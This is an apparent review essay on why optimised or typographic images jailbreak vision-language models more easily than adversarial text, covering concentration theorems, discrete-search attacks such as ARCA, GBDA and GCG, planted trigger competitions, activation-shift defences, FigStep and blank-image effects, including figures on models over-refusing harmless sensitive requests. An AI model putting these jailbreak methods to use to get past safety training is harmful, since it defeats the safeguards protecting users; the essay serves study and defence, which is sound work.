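Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to any space in which concentration occurs, provided the classifier already makes some errors. One relevant case covers inputs made of $n$ independent parts, which can be discrete, and measures distance by the number of parts the attacker changes. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of such inputs, their bound implies that an attacker can make it wrong on 99% by changing about $3\sqrt{n}$ parts. That is 18 out of 32 parts, 96 out of 1,000, or 1,178 out of 150,528.

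Neither the words of a real text nor the pixels of a photograph are independent. But insofar as the theorem applies, it applies to both, and it implies that longer inputs are easier to attack, whether they are images or text. Discreteness need not make the errors hard to find, since *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks on such spaces whose running time grows only polynomially with $n$. Concentration therefore supports the part of the common explanation about dimension but not the part about continuity.

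### Enlarged images separate size from content

Researchers can test the effect of dimension alone by enlarging images, which adds pixels but no information. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, trained linear classifiers on handwritten 3s and 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and at 200 by 200. The larger images had more than 50 times as many pixels, but the adversarial changes were just as visible as in the smaller ones. They concluded that "the dimensionality argument does not hold".

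The table above shows how this can happen. Suppose we replace each pixel with $k$ identical copies. A classifier that gives each copy $1/k$ of the original weight produces the same outputs as before, and an attacker with the same budget per pixel can shift the outputs by the same amount. The weights therefore shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

Shafahi and colleagues ran a similar test with neural networks. They enlarged the images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by replacing each pixel with a block of $b \times b$ identical pixels. After ordinary training, the networks for larger images were far easier to fool, but this difference came from the training. Shafahi and colleagues proved that if every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable to changes of Euclidean size $\varepsilon$, then every classifier of the enlarged digits is equally vulnerable to changes of size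 $b\varepsilon$, and vice versa. Enlargement also multiplies the Euclidean size of the image itself by $b$, so relative to that size, the best possible classifier is no easier or harder to fool.

Adversarial training, or training on attacked images, brought the networks close to this prediction. The change needed to fool them doubled each time the image width doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels.

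Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw the same pattern when they enlarged CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, from 32 to 256 pixels per side. Accuracy didn't depend on image size, but after ordinary training vulnerability grew with $\sqrt{n}$, as their theorem predicts for untrained networks. Stronger adversarial training weakened this dependence and eventually removed it, but also reduced accuracy somewhat. (They tested with changes of 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one brightness level.) Ordinary training apparently doesn't shrink a deep network's gradients enough to offset the increase in pixels, although smaller gradients are possible.

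An image's content seems to matter more than its number of pixels. Shafahi and colleagues compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of values (3,136 against 3,072). The photograph classifiers were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Photographs vary in many more ways than enlarged digits, whose neighbouring pixels are nearly always alike. The team attributes most of the difference in vulnerability to the photographs' greater complexity.

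A classifier's vulnerability can also change while the dimension and the data stay fixed. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) describes how to add weight to a linear classifier along a direction in which natural images don't vary, such as one made up of the border pixels of digit images, which are always blank. The classifier performs as well as before on natural images, but an attacker can now control its output by changing those pixels.

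Gilmer and colleagues estimated how much concentration limits classifiers of real images. They constructed a set that contains 1% of MNIST digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a random digit. An ordinary network they trained misclassified 0.7% of digits, and the nearest error was on average 1.3 away from a digit. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a classifier that is wrong on 1% of them to keep its errors about five times as far away.

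*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) reports a similarly large gap, in most settings, between the best hardened classifiers and the limits that concentration implies for MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) gives a sharper estimate. For CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255, the best possible classifier could have an error rate under attack as low as 6.3%, close to the error rate that the calculation assumes without an attack. This does not show that anyone could train such a classifier. The paper concludes that concentration is not an important cause of the vulnerability of existing classifiers on these datasets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment, still presents the sphere bound with the caveat that real images may lie near a structured, low-dimensional surface.

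### Counting images and texts

Qi and colleagues supported their intuition with a count of the two spaces. An image for MiniGPT-4 has 150,528 values with 256 levels each, so there are $256^{150{,}528}$ possible images, or about $10^{362{,}507}$. With a dictionary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{128}$ possible texts of 32 tokens. The arithmetic is right. (Vicuna's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, which raises the count to $10^{144}$ and makes no difference to the argument.)

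Counting the possible inputs would settle the question if harmful inputs made up the same share of both spaces. If one input in $10^{200}$ made the model misbehave, the $10^{128}$ possible texts would almost certainly include no such input, while about $10^{362{,}307}$ images would make it misbehave.

But a larger space doesn't necessarily contain the same share of harmful inputs, or any new kind of harmful input. If a developer doubled the width and height of the images and had the model first average each block of four pixels, the number of possible images would rise to about $10^{1{,}450{,}030}$, but the rest of the model would receive essentially the same pictures as before. The attacker would gain almost nothing from the vast number of new versions of each harmful picture.

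MiniGPT-4 also reduces its input, though in a more complicated way, by compressing all the pixels into 32 vectors. Many different images must lead to nearly the same vectors, so there are far fewer meaningfully different inputs than images. The image attacker probably still has more choice than the text attacker, whose vectors must come from the embedding table. It is hard to say how much more, because that depends on which small differences between vectors affect the output.

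Bailey and colleagues' results show that the number of possible inputs predicts an attack's success poorly. Under a budget of 2/255, each pixel value can take at most five levels, which still allows up to about $10^{105{,}214}$ images. Yet the image attack limited to that budget jailbroke LLaVA far less often than a text attack using 32 tokens.

### An attacker who can choose any input

The theorems about classifiers concern errors close to an original input. They fit an attacker who wants a photograph to look unchanged, but not a jailbreak. Qi and colleagues themselves observe that the small limits on perturbations that many defences assume no longer apply to jailbreaks.

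For such an attacker, the concentration theorems assume what needs proving, which is that harmful inputs exist. They start from a classifier that makes errors on some share of inputs, whether text or images, and conclude that most inputs are near an error. An attacker who can choose any input doesn't need to start near an error, but still has to find one somewhere in the allowed set.

The classification errors covered by the theorems are also easier to produce than many of the outputs a chatbot attacker wants. A ten-class classifier is wrong if it gives any of nine labels, whereas a language model that must output one fixed 20-token sentence, again with a dictionary of 10,000 words, has to pick it out of $10^{80}$ sequences. Applying a concentration theorem to this task would first require showing that enough inputs already lead to that sentence, and the works above, which study classifiers,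 do not estimate how many do. A scaling law from Stanislav Fort and a proof claimed by Wang et al. deal with language models more directly.

The linear argument is also somewhat weaker, because its central quantity, $\varepsilon m n$, is a product that an attacker can make large through many small changes or fewer large ones. If a photograph must look unchanged, the attacker can make only small changes, so the number of pixels is crucial. A text attacker who doesn't care about readability can replace every token, and each replacement may move an embedding a long way. Comparing the two attacks by $n$ alone ignores the sizes of the changes and the weights.

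Shafahi and colleagues also point out that even where adversarial examples exist, finding them could be too computationally difficult for attacks to work in practice. Text attackers may face this problem.

The argument for the image space is stronger as a claim about how easily an attacker can search for a successful image. A PGD step lowers the loss by about $\alpha \lVert g \rVert_1$, which adds up contributions from all 150,528 pixel values. With so many dimensions, even a very short step can lower the loss substantially. Because pixel values are continuous, the attacker can take thousands of these steps, recomputing the gradient each time. This argument doesn't require the final image to resemble the original, and it is consistent with the lower losses that images reached in the 2023 experiment. But the advantage depends on how large a trained vision-language model's gradients are, and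 the proof that gradients grow with dimension covers only simpler, untrained networks.

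## The view that text attacks were only badly optimised

If an image attacker's main advantage is an easier search, a better way of searching text might remove much of that advantage. Carlini and colleagues made the main case for this view. They found an even larger gap between image and text attacks than Qi and colleagues did, but they attributed it to the weakness of the text attacks then available and argued that it was poor evidence that language models resist adversarial text.

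### Thirty tokens against one image

They tried two text attacks. ARCA is the attack from the first section that averages several gradient estimates before it shortlists tokens. GBDA, which comes from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), searches over probabilities instead of tokens. It gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at every position, and adjusts this table of probabilities, $\Theta$, to minimise the expected loss:

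$$\min_{\Theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathrm{Cat}(\Theta)}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right]$$

$x \sim \mathrm{Cat}(\Theta)$ means that each token of $x$ is drawn at random with those probabilities. Probabilities are continuous, so the attacker can follow a gradient in small steps, as with an image. At the end, the attacker takes the most probable token at each position.

Each attack could add 30 tokens to a user's message and had to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. Chatbot software adds a marker after the user's message to open the model's turn, and the attacker can't change that marker. ARCA's developers had let the attacker control the text right up to the output, which makes the attack easier. Carlini and colleagues placed the adversarial tokens before or after the user's question.

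| Model (success rates in %) | ARCA, before question | GBDA, before question | ARCA, after question | GBDA, after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (no chat or safety training) | 67 | 12 | 84 | 16 |
| LLaMA (chat training only) | 2 | 1 | 61 | 10 |
| Vicuna (chat and safety training) | 6 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

The image attack used toxic phrases and conversations from the same collections. It succeeded every time, within 500 PGD steps, on LLaVA, on two versions of MiniGPT-4 and on LLaMA-Adapter, another open vision-language model, although some of these models needed larger changes to the image than others. MiniGPT-4 uses Vicuna as its language model, so a model that withstood at least 92% of the text attacks gave way to every image. (The paper's link for Vicuna leads to a variant with RLHF training. This matters little here, because the image attack beat MiniGPT-4 both with and without RLHF.)

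Safety training explains only part of the text attacks' failure. When the adversarial tokens came before the question, ARCA did no better on LLaMA, which had no safety training, than on Vicuna. It did much better on LLaMA only when the tokens came after the question. GBDA, which uses a continuous search, did worse than ARCA in every comparison, so a continuous search is not enough when the result still has to be a sequence of tokens.

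### Tests with a known solution

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, which introduced ARCA, had already encountered the problem of telling whether an attack failed because the model was robust or because the attack was weak. Its attacks usually failed to make GPT-2 produce a given three-token toxic phrase, and the paper says some failures "may be inevitable", since there may be no prompt that produces the phrase.

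It partly remedied this by counting only the phrases for which at least one attack had found a prompt. On those, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29% and GBDA 4%. AutoPrompt is the text search that Qi and colleagues used, so their comparison relied on an attack much weaker than the best available. But this measure leaves out every phrase that all three attacks missed, so it can't show a weakness they share.

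A stricter test uses cases where the researchers know that a solution exists. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed such a test for image classifiers with defences against attack. They replaced only the classifier's last layer, training the new one to distinguish slightly altered copies of an image from copies altered by the full amount the attacker was allowed. Every copy in the second group was then a successful adversarial image for the new classifier. If an attack failed to find an adversarial image, it was too weak to show that the original classifier was robust.

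The attacks used to evaluate 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of these defences with stronger attacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that stronger attacks also broke the other two. Researchers had therefore used weak attacks on images too, even though image inputs are continuous.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found adversarial images by brute force instead of planting them. A complete search around an image is impossible, so they searched only slices of one to six dimensions, testing points on a grid and at random. They then checked whether PGD could find adversarial images in the same slices. On an undefended classifier, one PGD run succeeded for 92% of the images that brute force had shown to be vulnerable, and ten runs succeeded for all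 of them. On a classifier whose defence made its internal functions discontinuous, one run succeeded for 63% and 20 runs for 91%.

Carlini and colleagues adapted the brute-force method to text. They looked for short Wikipedia passages after which GPT-2 nearly always produces the same output. After "Barack", for example, the output is almost always "Obama", but it may be a closing bracket if the earlier text opened a bracket before the name. To find such rare outputs, they put many sequences of tokens in front of each passage and recorded GPT-2's output for each sequence. They tried every sequence of a given length or, if there were too many, a million random ones. The attack then had to find a sequence that produced the rarest output.

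They fixed the target's probability at one in a million and let the attacker control 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. The results below are averages over eight sets of cases.

| Tokens allowed, compared with the known solution | Cases ARCA solved (%) | Cases GBDA solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 times as many | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| 5 times as many | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| 10 times as many | 30.6 | 9.5 |

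ARCA missed most targets even though solutions, while rare, were numerous. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion sequences of two tokens. If one in a million works, about 2,500 are solutions. At the same rate, there are about $10^{88}$ solutions of 20 tokens.

The paper lists brute force at 100% because the test included only cases that brute force had already solved. If each guess has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a fresh set of a million random guesses would succeed in about 63% of cases, since the chance that they all fail is $(1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.37$. That is still far above ARCA's rate, but it takes a million runs of the model.

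PGD's 92% and ARCA's 11.1% come from very different tasks, so the size of the difference means little. But the results suggest that PGD usually finds an adversarial image when there is one, whereas ARCA often misses adversarial text that exists. Carlini and colleagues observe that ARCA and GBDA largely succeed at the tasks their developers had in mind, but that controlling an output is much harder when fixed text separates it from the adversarial text.

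### The conjecture and its two premises

From these results, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that an "improved NLP optimization attack may be able to induce harmful output" in an aligned language model. (NLP, or natural language processing, here means text.) They thought so because image attacks had shown that some embedding vectors make these models misbehave, and because existing text attacks had missed solutions known to exist.

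A plausible reason text attacks were so weak is that researchers had been working on a different problem. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced GCG, describes its method as fairly straightforward and largely a series of small changes to earlier ones. It suggests that earlier researchers had mostly tried to fool text classifiers, where the altered text must keep its original meaning for the error to count. An error on gibberish shows little in that setting, so few people had reason to search all possible token sequences for one that controls a model's output.

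GCG soon jailbroke some aligned models, as the conjecture predicted. In September 2023, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* called the discrete nature of text "only a temporary roadblock". The 2023 evidence alone supported this less strongly than the phrase suggests, because neither premise shows that harmful text exists for a given aligned model.

### A rare output is not a harmful one

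The brute-force cases involve harmless outputs from GPT-2, a small model with no safety training. Carlini and colleagues chose it because brute force takes a lot of computation, and they reasoned that an attack that fails on an easy model is unlikely to succeed on a harder one. This is a good reason to distrust ARCA's failures on Vicuna, but it doesn't show that a stronger attack would have succeeded there.

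With 30 tokens after the question, ARCA produced the toxic phrase 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 8% on Vicuna. The attack was the same, so the drop must come from some difference between the models. Vicuna might have fewer harmful inputs, or its harmful inputs might be harder for ARCA to find. Zimmermann and colleagues similarly write that an attack's strength depends on the model it is meant to test.

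Harmful inputs could also be far rarer than one in a million. A vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens gives about $10^{135}$ sequences of 30 tokens. If one in $10^{100}$ made Vicuna produce a given toxic phrase, there would be $10^{35}$ such sequences, but brute force would never find one. An attack could pass the GPT-2 test and still miss them all. If there were none, every attack would fail, however good the search.

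A later competition provided more relevant evidence. Its organisers planted secret triggers in five safety-trained models, so that adding the right tokens to a question would produce harmful answers, and entrants had to find triggers that worked. According to the *Competition Report* (2024), the search covered 15 positions with 32,000 possible tokens each, or about $4 \times 10^{67}$ sequences, and some teams found triggers very close to the planted ones. Text search can therefore find a harmful trigger that is known to exist in an aligned model. But training the models to respond to these triggers may have left traces that made them easier to find than an accidental weakness.

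In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) used GCG and a simpler search to look for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. On Falcon-7B, a model with no safety training, they succeeded 97% of the time when the target was the word that actually came next in a Wikipedia text. When they drew targets evenly from the most to the least likely token, they succeeded 46% of the time. Some of the least likely tokens needed a prompt of four tokens or fewer, so an output that starts out unlikely can still be reachable. Without a planted solution, we can't tell whether the other 54% of these evenly drawn targets were impossible or the search missed them.

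### Vectors that no token matches

The premise about images has a different weakness. Let $E$ be the set of token embeddings, $k$ the number of positions, $d$ the length of an embedding and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. A soft prompt can use any vectors, including those in $E$, so

$$\min_{u \in \mathbb{R}^{k \times d}} \mathcal{L}(u) \;\le\; \min_{u \in E^{k}} \mathcal{L}(u)$$

*Prefix-Tuning* (2021) makes the same point when it treats the performance of freely trained embeddings as an upper limit on the performance of text prompts. A successful image attack shows that the left-hand side is small, but the right-hand side could still be large.

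The toy model from the first section shows how much worse the best token can be than the best soft prompt. The loss was $(x-1)^2 + 9y^2$, so a soft prompt could reach zero at $(1, 0)$, while the best token, B, reached 0.09. Without B in the vocabulary, the soft prompt would still reach zero, but no token would improve on the starting loss of 1.

Trained soft prompts behave differently from the text nearest to them. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks while pulling each prompt towards the embeddings of an unrelated text. The prompts for judging whether film reviews were positive reached 91.9% accuracy, against 92.4% without the pull, even though their nearest tokens spelled out the unrelated text almost word for word. They warn that results for continuous prompts may not carry over to discrete ones.

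There are also theoretical reasons to expect a difference. Bhargava and colleagues studied a single self-attention layer, the part of a language model in which the vectors at different positions exchange information. They proved that $k$ vectors chosen by an attacker cannot produce a given output if, at any position $i$ of the fixed text,

$$\lVert Y^{\max,i}_{x,\perp} \rVert > k\,\gamma_i$$

The left-hand side measures how much of the layer's output for the fixed text alone points away from the target. The $\gamma_i$ on the right grows with the maximum length of the attacker's vectors. Token embeddings have a fixed maximum length, so the theorem can rule out an output for a text attacker without ruling it out for an attacker using longer soft vectors. Adding tokens also raises the limit. But the theorem covers only one layer, and a full model has many layers with other operations between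 them.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a similar limit in whole models. Training determines how a model updates its internal state as it reads, which strongly restricts what tokens can make it do. Soft prompts can partly escape this restriction. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) cites a setting, identified by Petrov and colleagues, where soft prompts can do more than text. These results don't show that harmful text is unlikely in any particular model.

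### The cost of the search

Carlini and colleagues agree that adversarial images are easier to find because images are continuous, which they write makes them "orders of magnitude simpler to create". But they dispute that the failure of text attacks is a sign that models are safe against text.

They conjecture only that a better text attack may succeed, not that it would need as little computation as an image attack. Harmful text could exist for every aligned model and still take a thousand times as much computation to find as a harmful image. Image attacks would then still be easier, for the reason Qi and colleagues gave. Text attacks would refute the common explanation only if they came close to image attacks in computation as well as success rate. Two years later, *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) still described reliable automated attacks on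 language models as a challenge, mainly because discrete tokens make it hard for the search to converge.

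## The view that images bypass the vocabulary and the safety training

The explanations so far are about how an attacker searches for a harmful input. But some images get harmful answers out of a vision-language model without any search. A picture of typed words can do it, and with some models a blank white picture is enough.

Researchers have offered two explanations for why image attacks may be easier that don't depend on pixels being continuous or numerous. One is that an image gives the language model vectors that no token could, in regions of the embedding space where its training never taught it to refuse. The other is that developers have taught refusals mostly with text, so a model may not refuse when part of a request arrives as an image.

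The two explanations are easy to confuse, but they predict that different fixes would work. If the position of the image vectors is the problem, moving them back to token embeddings should restore the refusals. If the safety training is the problem, a developer could fix it by training on images and leave the vectors where they are.

### Moving image vectors back to the vocabulary

Ding, Li and Zhang (2024), in *ETA*, a paper about a defence for vision-language models, tested the vocabulary explanation directly. They replaced each image vector $h$ with the token embedding closest to it in direction:

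$$\tilde{h} = \arg\max_{e \in E} \frac{h^{\top} e}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert e \rVert}$$

where $E$ is the set of token embeddings. The language model then received only vectors that text could also have produced. On the harmful test set of SPA-VL, a safety dataset for vision-language models, this reduced the rate of unsafe answers by 7%.

Ding and colleagues call the reduction direct evidence that models fail to refuse primarily because image vectors are outliers. The reduction seems too small to support "primarily", since most of the unsafe answers remained after every image vector was replaced with its nearest vocabulary token. The swap also discards visual detail, so part of the reduction may have occurred because the model could no longer identify what the picture showed. But the test could also understate the effect, because a string of nearest tokens is not normal text either.

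These were ordinary images. The swap would probably damage an optimised image more, but that would be weak evidence for the vocabulary explanation, because rounding tends to ruin any input that depends on exact values. Soft prompts allow a cleaner test because they go outside the vocabulary without using an image.

An image's embedding also doesn't have to be far from text embeddings. In *Unaligning Everything*, Salman, Bin Shams and Liu (2024) changed photographs imperceptibly so that their embeddings matched those of arbitrary texts. However, they did this in encoders that turn a whole text into one vector, not in a language model's token table.

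### Whether visual training makes models forget refusals

Developers usually turn a language model into a vision-language model by training it on images paired with instructions and answers, a method called visual instruction tuning. In *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) suspected that this training makes models less likely to refuse harmful requests. They compared three open vision-language models with the language models they were built on: LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna-13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat-7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat-7B.

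Each model received 40 questions on eight prohibited subjects, first on their own and then with four text prompts known to have jailbroken ChatGPT. The vision-language models also received an image with each question, either a blank one or a relevant one from LLaVA's training data. The researchers labelled all 1,800 answers by hand.

All three vision-language models gave harmful answers more often than their language models did. LLaVA gave 27.5% more harmful answers than Vicuna with the jailbreak prompts and 6% more without them. These figures appear to be percentage points. If so, the 6% gap is two or three answers out of 40.

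Pantazopoulos and colleagues favour forgetting as the explanation, but their design can't separate it from the effect of the image. They compared language models given only text with vision-language models that always received an image, even if it was blank. Running LLaVA on text alone would have separated the two effects.

Other evidence on whether visual tuning makes a model forget its safety training is mixed. Ding and colleagues report that the tuning weakens a model's safety even when it gets no image. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, cite two studies that found very little damage to the tuned language model. Forgetting can't explain the attacks on MiniGPT-4, because its developers kept Vicuna's weights frozen. Carlini and colleagues note this, and their image attack on the model still succeeded every time. Vicuna's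 refusals may never have covered images.

### How an image shifts the internal state

If refusals learned from text don't carry over to images, there should be evidence of this in the model's activations, the vectors it computes at each layer. Zou and colleagues looked for it in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They paired requests with images, then made a text version of each pair by replacing the image with a caption. A linear classifier using these activations distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones about 90% of the time for the text versions, but only about 65% for the versions with images.

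They also trained a classifier on the text versions of the requests and applied it to the image versions. It labelled about 70% of the unsafe requests as safe. The image had moved the activations towards those of harmless text.

Zou and colleagues then tried to undo the movement. Let $s$ be the average activation for safe text minus the average for unsafe text, and let $m$ be the activation for an image request minus the activation for its captioned version. They subtract from the image activation $x$ only the part of $m$ that lies along $s$:

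$$\hat{x} = x - \frac{m \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s$$

If $s$ points along the first axis and the image moves the activation by $(3, 4)$, the correction removes the 3 and keeps the 4. This should preserve most of the information the model has extracted from the image.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correction cut the attack success rate for pictures of written words from 69.3% to 39.7%. That is below the 49.2% for text requests, so the correction may do more than cancel the effect of the image. Misjudgements of harmless requests as unsafe rose by at most 1.6%, so it didn't simply make the models refuse everything. This is better evidence than a correlation would be, because changing the activations changed the behaviour. *Internal Activation Revision* (2025) reports a similar result with a different correction, which lowered attack success by averages of 34% to 53% on four benchmarks.

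Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, agree that images shift activations but dispute what the shift does. They argue that in the earlier work, the harmful part of a request was often only in the picture, so a model could comply because it had misunderstood the request. They instead used requests whose text was openly harmful. The activations fell into three distinct groups: harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it complied with. Many of the harmful answers contained safety warnings. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model still detects the harm but doesn't refuse.

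Refused and obeyed requests differ just before the answer begins, which is unsurprising because the activations at that point largely determine the answer. The more informative finding is that obeyed harmful requests stay distinct from harmless ones. This is evidence against the idea that images cause the model to represent harmful requests as safe, at least when the text itself is explicit.

Both groups found that an image without content has some effect. On HADES, a set of harmful requests, adding a blank image raised the jailbreak success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28 points. Wei and colleagues also added varying amounts of noise to generated pictures. The shift and the success rate both grew as more of the harmful content remained visible.

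Wei and colleagues also measured optimised images. Those that worked moved the activations further from refusal towards compliance than those that failed, so optimisation may work partly by enlarging a shift that ordinary images already cause. However, they defined this direction by comparing HADES requests that were obeyed with ones that were refused, and the optimised images came from the attack published with that dataset, so some link between success and the size of the shift was to be expected.

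### A blank image can also strengthen refusals

A broader comparison makes it hard to argue that images inherently weaken refusals. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached the same blank image to every request in a test, so the image carried no information about any particular request. They measured how often the models obeyed harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones on sensitive subjects.

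| Model (%, no image → blank image) | Harmful requests obeyed | Sensitive but harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 → 0 | 12 → 63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 1 | 12 → 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 → 5 | 11 → 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 → 13 | 16 → 13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 → 7 | 38 → 37 |
| InternVL3-8B | 5 → 2 | 48 → 55 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48 → 81 | 4 → 2 |

With the blank image, Pixtral complied with far more harmful requests, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's compliance rate rose by 39 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped complying with harmful requests altogether, though it also refused most of the sensitive but harmless questions.

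The companies behind the first four models might be filtering requests before the model sees them. But Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, themselves with no filter, and its refusal rate on the sensitive but harmless requests rose by about 30 percentage points when a blank image was added. For two earlier generations of the same model family, the rate changed by only 8 and 1 points, and neither change was statistically significant.

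Input length doesn't explain the effect either. Qwen3-VL refused 54% of these requests as plain text and 86% when they came with a large blank image, which takes up 2,304 positions in the model's input. When filler text of about the same length replaced the image, it refused 54%.

A blank image can make a model refuse more often, which would not be expected if leaving the vocabulary were enough to turn refusals off. The safety-training explanation fits this result better, because developers can teach a model to be more careful with images or fail to. However, Zhang and colleagues could not inspect the hosted models' internals and do not claim to know why the effect appears. The learned caution also looks crude, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate was 22 percentage points higher with a blank black image than with a blank white one.

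Caution learned for one kind of image request may not extend to another. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares harmful questions about an image with matching requests to locate something in it. Before safety training on image requests, Qwen3-VL-8B's activations for the questions extended towards the region associated with refusal, while its activations for the location requests stayed closer to the region associated with compliance. The training moved activations for the location requests towards refusal and left those for harmless requests roughly where they were.

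### Pictures of written words

Typographic attacks put words into a picture for the model to read. FigStep, the best known, rewrites a harmful instruction as the heading of a list, renders it as an image and prompts the model to fill in the items. The attacker doesn't need gradients, model weights or a search over pixels, so when such an attack works, continuous optimisation can't be the reason.

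Zou and colleagues tested five open models on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. MM-SafetyBench presents harmful requests as text alone, with a generated picture of the subject, or with a picture of the key words.

| Model (attack success rate, %) | Text only | Generated picture | Picture of words | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.2 | 45.4 | 69.3 | 62.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 35.2 | 37.8 | 60.5 | not reported |
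| MiniGPT-4-7B | 52.7 | 48.0 | 72.0 | 12.5 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 46.6 | 43.3 | 69.0 | 28.7 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 49.2 | 49.3 | 74.4 | 25.3 |

Pictures of words raised the average success rate by 19 to 25 points on every model, while generated pictures barely changed it. The increase was much larger for some types of request. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the success rate rose from 10.2% as text to 70.3% as pictures of words for requests about illegal activity, and from 15.2% to 72.6% for requests about fraud.

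The judge here only checked for refusal phrases, so a model that misread the picture and gave a harmless reply would count as jailbroken. The absolute rates are therefore probably too high. FigStep also rewords the instruction as well as putting it in an image, so a fair test would give the model the same reworded instruction as text. Its success rate ranges from 12.5% on MiniGPT-4 to 62.4% on LLaVA-1.5.

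ECSO, one of the defences in the same experiments, has the model check its own answer. If the answer looks unsafe, ECSO replaces the image with a caption and asks again. This reduced FigStep's success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 62.4% to 9.7%. The check may account for some of the drop, but the result is what we would expect if the language model could refuse the content once it arrived as text.

Typographic attacks therefore support the safety-training explanation fairly well. They are less informative about the vocabulary explanation, because a picture of words changes both where the vectors lie and the kind of input that the safety training has to cover. They also don't make optimised images less dangerous, because a picture of words can get a request past a refusal but comes nowhere near giving the attacker the exact control over an answer that optimised images gave in Bailey and colleagues'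 experiments.

### The same kind of input, but different models

A model's design also affects how much an attacker has to change an image. Carlini and colleagues started from images of random noise and ran PGD until the model produced a chosen toxic phrase. They measured the distortion as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

| Model | Mean distortion | How the image enters the language model |
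|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.86 ± 0.17 | Linear layer into a retrained Vicuna |
| MiniGPT-4 (no RLHF) | 2.51 ± 1.45 | Q-Former into a frozen Vicuna |
| MiniGPT-4 (RLHF) | 2.71 ± 2.12 | Q-Former into a frozen Vicuna |
| LLaMA Adapter | 3.91 ± 0.36 | Learned prompts inside the model |

All of these changes are small. If the image has 150,528 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, a distortion of 0.86 spread evenly would change each value by just over half a brightness level, and a distortion of 3.91 would change each by about two and a half levels. Even smaller changes may work, because the attack stopped as soon as it succeeded and didn't search for the smallest one.

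By Carlini and colleagues' own figures, the other models needed 2.9 to 4.5 times as much distortion as LLaVA, although the paper calls LLaVA ten times as vulnerable. All these models take continuous, high-dimensional images, so the common explanation, which relies on those properties alone, can't account for the difference. Something about how the models process images must account for part of it.

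It is hard to say why attacks on LLaVA needed less distortion than attacks on MiniGPT-4. LLaVA's developers retrained Vicuna, which may have weakened its refusals, while MiniGPT-4's developers did not. LLaVA also lacks MiniGPT-4's Q-Former, which compresses an image into 32 vectors, so an attacker may have more direct control over what LLaVA's language model receives. The two models also use different image encoders. Any of these differences could lower the distortion, and the experiment did not test them separately.

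In this small group of models, the amount of text safety training poorly predicts how much image distortion an attack needs. The MiniGPT-4 with RLHF needed barely more distortion than the one without, and the difference was far smaller than the variation within either model's results. LLaMA Adapter needed the most, although it builds on LLaMA, which had no safety training. This is only weak evidence against the safety-training explanation, because forcing a model to say a particular phrase is harder than stopping it from refusing.

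### What missing safety training leaves unexplained

Defenders of the common explanation can reply that ordinary images were much less effective than most optimised ones in experiments by Qi and colleagues and by Bailey and colleagues. If images simply fell outside the safety training, any image should have worked about as well as an optimised one.

The blank-image results weaken this reply for some models. The rises of 28 to 39 points on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 33 points on Pixtral are substantial, and an attacker gets them without any effort. Studies that compare an optimised image only with an ordinary one don't measure this part of the effect, because the ordinary image may already have weakened the model's refusals.

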